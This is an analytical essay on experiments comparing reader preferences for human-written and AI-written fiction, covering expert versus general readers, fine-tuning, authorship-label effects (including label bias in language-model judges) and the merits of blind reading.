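A fair comparison of expert and general readers has to give both groups the same texts, as Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) did in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's (MFA) programmes in creative writing and had them imitate 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Haruki Murakami, in excerpts of up to 450 words. For each author, the writers received 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the excerpt should contain. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro (all 2024) received the same material in a prompt.

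The 28 writers then judged the excerpts, along with 516 college graduates from Britain and the United States. They read a human excerpt and a machine excerpt without the authors' names and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they saw the passage that both excerpts were imitating and chose the one that better captured its style. Three of the trained writers and 19 general readers judged each pair, and no writer judged their own work.

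Chakrabarty and colleagues also produced a second kind of machine text. They bought the complete works of 30 of the authors, all living, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and used GPT-4o to describe what happened in each passage. They then fine-tuned (further trained) a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the descriptions back into the author's own passages. They left out the passages that the human writers had imitated and checked that the new excerpts didn't copy sentences from the books.

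The study reports its results as odds ratios. If readers choose the machine's excerpt with probability p, its odds of winning are p / (1 − p), and the human excerpt's odds are (1 − p) / p. Dividing the machine's odds by the human's gives

odds ratio = (p / (1 − p))²

An odds ratio of 1 means no preference, and a ratio below 1 means that readers prefer the human excerpt. Odds ratios can make a preference look larger than it is. If readers choose the machine excerpt 60 per cent of the time, its odds are 1.5 and the human excerpt's are 0.67, so the ratio is 2.25, although the machine excerpt is chosen only 1.5 times as often. The table converts the published ratios into approximate shares.

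| Readers and question | Odds ratio, prompted | Share choosing the machine | Odds ratio, fine-tuned | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, quality | 0.13 | 27% | 1.87 | 58% |
| General readers, quality | 1.82 | 57% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Trained writers, style | 0.16 | 29% | 8.16 | 74% |
| General readers, style | 1.06 | 51% | 16.65 | 80% |

A companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), reports a stronger preference on quality, with 82.7 per cent of experts choosing human writing over prompted text. The two figures are consistent if the companion paper counts the majority verdict on each pair. When three readers each choose the human excerpt with probability 0.735, at least two of them do so about 83 per cent of the time. If 0.13 were ordinary odds, the experts would have chosen the human excerpt 88 per cent of the time, which is hard to reconcile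 with the companion paper.

For prompted text, the trained writers judged the machine's excerpt better written about 27 per cent of the time, and the general readers about 57 per cent. Both groups judged the same pairs, so the 30-point gap must come from the readers or from how they did the task.

Fine-tuning raised the machine's share among experts by about the same amount, from 27 to 58 per cent. How a developer produces a text can therefore affect the result as much as who reads it. The gap between experts and general readers narrowed to about 12 points but remained statistically significant. Dropping 20 of the authors doesn't explain the change, because Chakrabarty and colleagues also compared the two kinds of machine text author by author. For a typical author, fine-tuning raised the machine's share by 13 points for quality and 34 for style.

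Fine-tuning didn't work equally well for every author. In an interview with the University of Michigan, Paramveer Dhillon said the model struggled with the style of Tony Tulathimutte, who uses internet slang and sharp changes of tone. He suggested that one reason was the small number of books available for training. That seems doubtful as a general explanation, since the gain from fine-tuning had almost no correlation with the amount of text across the 30 authors.

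The study's title somewhat overstates what the experiment showed. The models competed against talented students imitating Atwood or Murakami, not against the novelists themselves. Each fine-tuned model had trained on an author's complete works, whereas the students received 20 passages. Each model also contributed only one excerpt, so the experts judged fine-tuning on 30 machine texts. A 450-word excerpt also needs very little plot. Dhillon expects imitation of an author's voice to carry over to longer work, but considers coherence across a whole book a harder problem.

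All the models in the study date from 2024, so the experts' rejection of prompted text may not apply to the strongest models of late 2026, which could well follow a style description better.

### Why the groups disagree

Training in writing is the most obvious explanation, and readers' reasons for their choices support it. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* reports that experts often pointed to the same feature of an excerpt. In one imitation of Cheryl Strayed, two experts cited the same elaborate comparison with an enamel-blue flowerpot as crucial to their decision. General readers' reasons were often less structured. Dhillon says that the experts objected to over-explained emotions, stock metaphors and unearned smoothness, while the general readers gave more weight to clarity and flow.

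But the trained writers had other advantages. They had already imitated some of these authors, so they knew the task firsthand. They also earned $75 for ten comparisons of quality, while the general readers earned about $15 an hour. Chakrabarty and colleagues excluded general readers who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison, but the two excerpts could total 900 words, which take nearly four minutes to read at an ordinary pace, so someone who skimmed for a minute would have passed. Readers also had to explain each choice in two or three sentences, which probably discouraged the laziest, but a reader who skims may still favour whichever text is easier to skim. Paying some general readers the experts' rate would help separate the effect of training from the effect of effort.

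Familiarity with machine prose is another possibility. The critics in *Pron vs Prompt* got better at recognising GPT-4's texts as they worked through the 60 titles, although nobody told them whether their guesses were right. Reading the same patterns repeatedly may also have made the texts less enjoyable.

The fine-tuning results fit this explanation. An AI-detection program flagged 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts as machine-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. The density of clichés explained about 16 per cent of the link between the detector's score and readers' choices among the prompted excerpts, and about 1 per cent after fine-tuning. The experts may have liked the fine-tuned excerpts because they had fewer clichés, or they may have been marking down whatever they recognised as machine-written, which fine-tuning prevented them from recognising. A study could test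 this by asking readers to choose first and then guess who wrote each excerpt. If experts still reject prompted excerpts that they mistake for human writing, they are reacting to the prose itself.

Knowing literature well doesn't make a reader familiar with machine writing. In a separate test, Porter and Machery asked people to identify poems written by GPT-3.5, and those who knew more about poetry did no better than the rest. Yet Davis found that a simple rule would have been right about 88 per cent of the time. The rule labels a poem as machine-written if it is a single couplet, a Shakespearean sonnet, or a set of four-line stanzas with one of two common rhyme schemes. Davis reasonably expects that readers would score very high if they first saw five human poems and five machine-written ones.

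Porter and Machery explain that people liked the machine's poems because they were easier to read. Their participants were more likely to write that a poem "doesn't make sense" when a person had written it. A poem by T. S. Eliot may reward an afternoon's study, but someone rating ten poems for an experiment won't spend that long on it. Davis, who considers GPT-3.5's poems banal, accepts this explanation.

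However, ease of reading doesn't explain everything general readers like. They chose the fine-tuned excerpts more often than the prompted ones, even though fine-tuning made the prose more like that of some very distinctive authors. If general readers wanted only smooth, generic writing, fine-tuning should have made them choose the machine's excerpts less often.

The choice of human poets also matters. Davis points out that most of the poets in the experiment weren't writing for a mass audience, and suggests that Longfellow, Kipling or Robert Frost might have done better. Four of the five poems by Chaucer were in Middle English, which few people can read comfortably. One of the machine's "Chaucer" poems copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*, with some lines missing.

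Of these explanations, only a difference between the groups of readers can explain the 30-point gap on identical pairs. Differences in training, familiarity, effort and tolerance for difficult prose could all contribute to it. But the choice of opponent probably explains much of the conflict between studies. Marco and colleagues never showed Pron's synopses to general readers, and they acknowledge that a wider audience might have seen a smaller gap.

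### An Italian novelist and 20 library visitors

A small Italian study gave general readers a story by a famous author. Farrell recruited 20 volunteers at a public library in Mortara, in northern Italy, and excluded two who didn't rate every story. The other 18 read "L'incosciente", a 1954 story by Alberto Moravia, and two stories in which GPT-4o (2024) imitated its plot and style. They rated how much they liked each story from 0 to 10, without knowing that any were machine-written.

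| Story | Average | Standard deviation | First places (including ties) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravia | 6.83 | 1.71 | 6 |
| GPT-4o, first story | 7.33 | 2.32 | 9 |
| GPT-4o, second story | 7.42 | 1.93 | 7 |

With 18 readers, these differences are well within the range of chance. The largest is 0.59 points, and its margin of error is about 1.3 points if a reader's scores for the two stories are unrelated. If readers who liked one story also tended to like the other, with a correlation of 0.5, the margin would still be about 0.9. Detecting a true difference of 0.59 four times out of five would take roughly 75 to 150 readers.

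The study can still rule out a very large difference. Even with the wider margin, readers like these are unlikely to prefer Moravia's story to the second machine story by more than about 0.7 points. Pron's lead over GPT-4 for creativity would be about 3 points on a scale from 0 to 10, and a study with even 18 readers would have detected a gap that large. This is evidence that general readers don't always rate a famous author's story far above a machine's.

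Farrell's study provides much less evidence about machine fiction as a whole, because it used only three stories. Farrell also chose the two machine stories that people in earlier experiments had been most likely to mistake for human writing, so the stories weren't typical of the model's output. The town is small, and some of the volunteers knew Farrell. At least two volunteers knew about the research on machine-written text, and one of them correctly identified both machine stories.

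In the comments, one reader said that Moravia reminded them of Nick Hornby, a contemporary English novelist, and others associated the machine's stories with Cesare Pavese or Italo Calvino. Some found the machine's stories predictable or moralising, so general readers can notice the faults that experts complain about. But none mentioned the grammatical errors and English-sounding phrases that Farrell had found in the same two stories. Translators in an earlier experiment did notice such things, but Farrell had asked them to find the machine-written text. A different question might have led the library visitors to pay more attention to the language.

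### Whose judgement should count

In 1757, David Hume argued that the standard of taste is the shared verdict of good critics, whose practice and wide comparison let them notice what others miss. The argument fits machine-written fiction well, because only someone who has read many stories by models can notice how alike they are. On this view, experts deserve extra weight because their judgments approximate those general readers would make if they had read much more.

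Researchers could test this claim. If it's right, general readers who spend a month reading machine-written stories should move towards the experts' opinions, and their preferences should change for reasons they can point to in the text. The critics' growing ability to spot GPT-4 only partly supports the claim, because readers can learn to recognise a style without learning to judge it well.

Experts can misjudge writing too. In the 1920s, the critic I. A. Richards gave students 13 poems without the poets' names. Davis quotes George Orwell's account of the results. The students were cool towards a sonnet by John Donne, who was then greatly admired, while some praised a poem by Alfred Noyes that Orwell considered bombast. One called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read. The students were not established critics, but their reactions fit the signs in the Dutch survey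 that readers agree partly because they know a work's reputation.

"Expert" is also a loose category that covers Spanish critics, literary agents and 28 young writers from American universities, who may share a taste learned from their teachers. Marco and colleagues acknowledge that their own division into experts and non-experts hides differences in training and ideology. Anyone who cites the experts' rejection of prompted text as authoritative should give equal weight to their preference for fine-tuned text.

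Giving every reader's rating equal weight avoids having to decide who counts as an expert. Most fiction is also written for people who read for pleasure, and equal weighting treats their enjoyment as valid even when critics disagree.

General readers made 2,850 of the 3,300 judgements of quality for the prompted excerpts. If every judgement counts equally, the machine gets about 53 per cent of the choices, even though the experts rejected it nearly three times out of four.

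Reporting expert and general readers' ratings separately is the better default. Davis compares a Whitman poem with an imitation and says that the Whitman is incomparably better, but that preferring the cheerful, shallow imitation may be perfectly reasonable. Both can be true because a reader can recognise that one poem has more merit and still feel like reading the other. If experts mostly rate merit and general readers mostly rate enjoyment, an average of their ratings doesn't measure either.

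Separate results for expert and general readers are less precise and can still hide disagreement within a group. For example, a single result for writing students would hide how they were split between the two kinds of reader described in *The Reader is the Metric*. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking both groups separate questions about merit and enjoyment and publishing the spread of answers within each group.

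Sometimes the weight given to experts and general readers doesn't change the overall result. Experts chose the fine-tuned excerpts as better written about 58 per cent of the time and general readers about 70 per cent, so the machine-written excerpts would have a majority under any weighting.

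## What readers are told about the author

Outside an experiment, readers usually know who wrote a story, or think they do. A label such as "written by ChatGPT" can change their opinion of a story even when the text is the same. So if a study labels every text truthfully, its results mix the effect of the text with the effect of the label.

A crossed design separates them by giving every text both labels. Researchers tell some readers of each story that a person wrote it and other readers that a machine did, so half of the labels are false. These invented averages are on a scale from 1 to 7:

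| | Label says "person" | Label says "machine" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories by people | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
| Stories by a model | 5.0 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| **Average** | 4.8 | 4.3 | |

Readers rated the model's stories 0.3 points higher than the human stories, which is the difference between the row averages. They rated stories 0.5 points higher when they believed a person wrote them, which is the difference between the column averages. The label had a slightly larger effect on the model's stories than on the human stories. Ratings fell by 0.6 points for the model's stories when readers thought a machine wrote them, and by 0.4 points for the human stories.

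A study with only true labels would compare 4.6 for the human stories with 4.4 for the model's and find that readers prefer the human stories. That would be correct for stories with true labels, but the preference comes from the label, since readers rate the model's stories higher when both carry the same label, whichever it is.

The table can't show whether the word "machine" lowers ratings or the word "person" raises them. Researchers could add a group of readers who see no label, although many of them would probably assume that a person wrote the story. The measured effect will also be too small if many readers don't believe the false labels.

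### Six short stories

In *Bot or not*, published in *Judgment and Decision Making*, Sears and Weisberg (2026) varied both who wrote a story and who readers were told had written it. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, 1,682 adults each read one of six short stories, three by people and three by ChatGPT on comparable themes. Readers gave ChatGPT's stories higher ratings, but they also gave higher ratings to stories labelled as human. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reports that ChatGPT's stories with a false human label got the highest ratings. In an earlier version of the paper, with 1,498 readers, both effects appeared in ratings of the stories' quality and of how absorbing they were.

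The experiment gives much better evidence about the label than about the writers. If the readers were spread evenly, about 280 people read each story, 140 with each label. The same six stories appeared under both labels, so differences between the stories can't explain the label's effect.

The effect of the text, however, comes from comparing three ChatGPT stories with three by human authors. If authorship made no difference and the six stories were ranked at random, ChatGPT's three would still take the top three places one time in 20. Three other human authors might have done better, and adding readers wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

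An earlier experiment, the University of Florida's *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (2024), found that readers gave lower ratings to stories labelled as AI-written, whoever had written them. ChatGPT's stories were only "nearly as good" as the human ones. The label had the same effect in both studies, but the comparison between human and machine stories came out differently, perhaps because of the choice of stories.

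In follow-up experiments, Sears and Weisberg had 905 people read both kinds of story and guess who wrote each. They did no better than chance, so the false labels in the main experiment were probably easy to believe. People who said they knew a lot about AI guessed somewhat better, but those who said they knew a lot about literature did not.

### Sixteen experiments on one penalty

Raj, Berg and Seamans tested the label much more thoroughly in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, with 16 experiments and 27,491 participants. In all but one experiment, all the text came from 2023 and 2024 versions of ChatGPT, and only the stated author varied.

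Readers gave ratings an average of 6.2 per cent lower when they believed AI was involved, according to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*. A story that would otherwise average 5.0 would get about 4.7. Good and bad stories usually differ by far more than that, but this penalty could easily reverse the order of two closely rated stories.

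Most of the experiments described in *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) were attempts to find conditions that would reduce or eliminate the penalty.

| What the researchers varied | Effect on the penalty |
|---|---|
| First or third person, poetry or prose, emotional tone, human or non-human characters | No consistent change |
| Judging the text as art, or for its coherence and objective quality | No clear change |
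| Reading an article about AI's impressive abilities beforehand | No clear change |
| Giving the AI a name, a gender and other human traits | Larger in one experiment, but not in two repeats |
| Saying that a person wrote the text with AI's help | About as large as for AI alone |

In one experiment, readers found prize-winning stories written by people 0.393 points less appealing if they believed that AI had written them, and 0.390 points less appealing if they believed that a person had written them with AI's help. Faults in machine-written prose can't explain these drops, because a person had written every story. The result also suggests that readers may mark down an author who admits to using AI for a few paragraphs about as much as one who used it for everything.

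The researchers' best explanation for the penalty was authenticity. Readers considered the text less authentic if they thought AI had been involved, and after the researchers allowed for this, the remaining penalty was no longer significant. But readers judged both the text and its authenticity after seeing the label, so a general dislike of AI could have lowered both ratings. The analysis therefore doesn't prove that a lack of authenticity caused the penalty.

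It's unclear whether familiarity with AI makes readers more tolerant. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) found that it did, in 990 evaluations of several kinds of writing, while Raj and colleagues found no consistent difference. The results may conflict because the two studies measured different things. In the 990 evaluations, readers rated the author's trustworthiness, competence and likability, and these ratings fell most for social and personal writing. Someone might mind AI authorship far more in a letter of condolence than in a ghost story.

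The last of the 16 experiments ran in June 2024, and attitudes may have changed since. The experiments also can't show how good machine-written fiction is, because they compared reactions to the same text.

### People and models with the same labels

In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) gave the same test to 556 people and 13 language models. The test was based on Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one dull anecdote about a bus passenger in 99 different styles. GPT-4 (2023) rewrote the anecdote in 30 of these styles, including a sonnet, science fiction and Cockney dialect. For each style, judges saw Queneau's version in English translation next to GPT-4's and chose the one that matched the style better.

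Some judges saw no labels, some saw true labels, and some saw the labels swapped. The table gives the share who chose GPT-4's version.

| Judges | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Effect of the labels | Cohen's h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points | 0.28 |
| Models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points | 0.70 |

Cohen's h measures the size of a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂:

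h = 2 arcsin √p₁ − 2 arcsin √p₂

By the usual rule of thumb, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The labels therefore had a fairly small effect on people and a fairly large effect on models.

Human readers' two labelled results average 54.7 per cent, close to the 55.3 per cent without labels. Both figures suggest a slight preference for GPT-4's text, and the labels shifted the result about equally in either direction. Judging how well a passage fits a style differs from judging its literary quality, though, since a perfect imitation of abusive language could be tedious to read.

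The human label named Queneau, so some people may have favoured a famous author rather than a human one. Haverals and Martin also tried calling the AI "award-winning", and then using neutral labels. The effect was about as large, but they ran these extra tests only on the models. Fame can't fully explain people's ratings either, because Raj and colleagues described the human author in most of their experiments only as a participant in an earlier study, and the penalty still appeared.

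One of the styles was a lipogram, a text that avoids a particular letter, in this case "e". Queneau's translator kept to the rule, but GPT-4 used the letter nine times. With true labels, 12 of 31 people chose GPT-4's version. Only 6 of 33 chose it when it was labelled as human, so the human label didn't help a text that visibly broke the rule, though these numbers are small. The models chose GPT-4's version more often under the human label, 64 per cent of the time compared with 29, and one model's output praised it for leaving out the letter.

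The models' explanations also changed with the label. They praised the phonetic spelling in Queneau's Cockney version as a commitment to the accent when the text was labelled as human-written, but called it a caricature or nearly incomprehensible when the text was labelled as AI-written.

The labels affected all 13 models more than they affected people. The effect ranged from 0.40 for Llama 4 Maverick (2025) to 1.50 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. In a second experiment, 14 models judged texts written by one another and by GPT-4, and the labels shifted their choices by 25.8 points. Developers who use a model as a judge should therefore remove any sign of authorship from the prompt, including the name of the system that wrote the story.

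### Ratings and behaviour

It costs nothing to give a story a low rating, so ratings may not predict what readers do with their own money and time. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, tested this with 654 people in the United States. Everyone read a short biography of the author Jason Brown, followed by a story that GPT-4 had written in Brown's style, up to about its midpoint. Half of them learned that ChatGPT had written the story. The others had every reason to believe that it was Brown's. The experiment then went as follows:

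1. The story stopped just as its main character, a professor, began to answer a student who had used AI for an assignment.
2. Readers stated the most they would give to read the ending, in money (up to 50 cents of their bonus) and in work (up to six minutes of typing).
3. A computer chose money or work and drew a price at random. Readers whose limit was at least that high would pay the price and read the ending. The price didn't depend on the limit they had stated, so nobody could save anything by understating it.
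4. Readers rated the story on seven points, including originality, atmosphere and whether it deserved publication in a top literary journal.

The AI label lowered the combined rating by 0.28 standard deviations. But the average offers from the groups with and without the label differed by only 0.2 cents and 0.04 minutes of work, and the group with the label spent about 2 per cent less time reading. The differences in offers and reading time were not statistically significant.

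Abel and Johnson conclude that a bias in ratings may not lead to a difference in behaviour, but the difference may simply have been too small for their experiment to detect. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher offered 4.8 cents more on average. If the label's effect followed the same pattern, a rating 0.28 standard deviations lower would reduce the offer by only about 1.3 cents. The measured difference in offers was 0.2 cents, with a p-value of 0.86, which implies a margin of error of roughly 2 cents, so the experiment could easily have missed a drop that small. The result rules out a large effect on offers, but it doesn't show that readers' behaviour contradicted their ratings.

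About 37 per cent of readers said they would pay more for human writing. With the label, these readers rated the story 0.5 standard deviations lower and spent slightly less time on it, but offered almost the same amount. The same calculation predicts a drop of about 2.4 cents in their offers, which would also be hard to detect in such a small group.

In a similar test in one of the experiments by Raj and colleagues, readers could give up a 10-cent bonus to read another text. The label made no significant difference to that choice. However, the label didn't clearly lower the text's appeal in that experiment either, unless the researchers had also given the AI human traits.

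Abel and Johnson acknowledge that their results may not apply to the decision to open a book with an AI label on the cover. Someone who has read half of a story may want to know how it ends, whoever wrote it, even if they might never open a book with that label. Abel and Johnson also point out that offers in an experiment are private, while some people may buy human-written books partly to show others what they value.

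Publishers can take the decision away from readers by withdrawing a book. The novelist Lionel Shriver describes how Hachette withdrew the horror novel *Shy Girl* in Britain and cancelled its American release. Readers had complained that the prose showed signs of AI, and a detection program had classified 78 per cent of it as AI-generated. The author blamed an editor, who had apparently used AI. The novel averaged 3.5 stars on Goodreads, and Shriver asks whether the use of AI matters if readers find the result entertaining.

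### For and against blind reading

An experiment that hides the author's identity assumes that it is irrelevant to judging the text. The best evidence for this approach is that labels change readers' opinions of things that shouldn't depend on the author. Abel and Johnson's readers found the same story more predictable and less atmospheric when they believed that ChatGPT had written it. Knowing the author might reasonably change how sincere a story seems, but it doesn't make the plot easier to predict. Readers who saw the label were also 8.5 percentage points more likely to think that the story's professor would go on to use AI.

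Blind reading also protects authors who are falsely accused of using AI. Marketplace's *Can you tell the difference between human- and AI-written fiction?* (2026) reports that some authors have lost publishing deals or had books withdrawn after such accusations. If readers can't reliably tell human fiction from machine fiction, some of these accusations are likely to be wrong. A jury that knew about an accusation might mark down a book that was written without AI.

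An essay published by The Booker Prizes describes a hypothetical future in which an AI novel wins the prize under a pseudonym, and its origin is revealed only at the last minute. If the prize is for the text alone, the judges have no reason to change their minds. Many readers would disagree, because they think of a novel as something one person has to say to another.

In an essay in the literary magazine AGNI, the writer describes not fully understanding a novel by José Saramago but feeling the "intimate presence" of another mind, which they call a big part of what they read for. Readers may also value a short story about a prison camp partly as testimony if they believe its author survived one. If they then learn that a model wrote it, the story is no longer testimony, although its prose is just as good. They can therefore value the story less without misjudging the prose.

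Literary theorists have argued for decades about whether readers should ignore the author. Haverals and Martin contrast Roland Barthes's essay "The Death of the Author", the most famous case for doing so, with experiments showing that readers use their idea of the author's intentions to understand a text. In one experiment, people found the same metaphors more meaningful when they believed a famous poet, rather than a computer program, had written them. In another, readers understood satire better when they knew what the author intended. Hiding the author's identity can therefore remove both prejudice and information that readers need.

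Some reasons for preferring human authors have little to do with the text. Of the readers who told Abel and Johnson that they would pay more for human writing, 81 per cent said it was more meaningful, 64 per cent said they cared about writers' livelihoods, and 33 per cent cited ethical or environmental concerns about AI. Wanting writers to earn a living is a good reason to buy their books, but it isn't evidence of the books' quality. It is harder to separate a story's literary quality from the question of whether it is more meaningful because a person wrote it.

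Blind reading is better for comparing two models, since knowing that a machine wrote both texts doesn't help readers choose between them. It is less suited to deciding whether machine-written fiction could replace human fiction, because many readers say they care who wrote a text, and blind reading withholds that information.

Readers can still guess who wrote a story when the author is hidden, as the trained writers may have done with the prompted excerpts. Asking for their guesses after they rate the story helps only partly, since a reader might suspect that a machine wrote a story just because it was bad.

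### Matching the design to the question

Each design answers a different question:

| Design | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| No labels | Which text do readers prefer when nobody tells them who wrote it? |
| True labels only | Which text do readers prefer when they know who wrote it? |
| One text with different labels | How much does a belief about the author change opinions of this text? |
| Human and machine texts, each with both labels | How large are the effects of the text and of the label, and does the label matter more for one kind of text? |
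| Labels, followed by a choice that costs money or time | Does a belief about the author change what readers do? |

Disclosure laws would make the results with true labels more useful to publishers. Michigan Ross notes that the US Congress is considering such legislation. If it passed, publishers would need to know how readers respond to a novel labelled as machine-written on its cover. A blind test would probably overstate that novel's popularity in a shop, and a test of the label alone would not measure the novel's quality.
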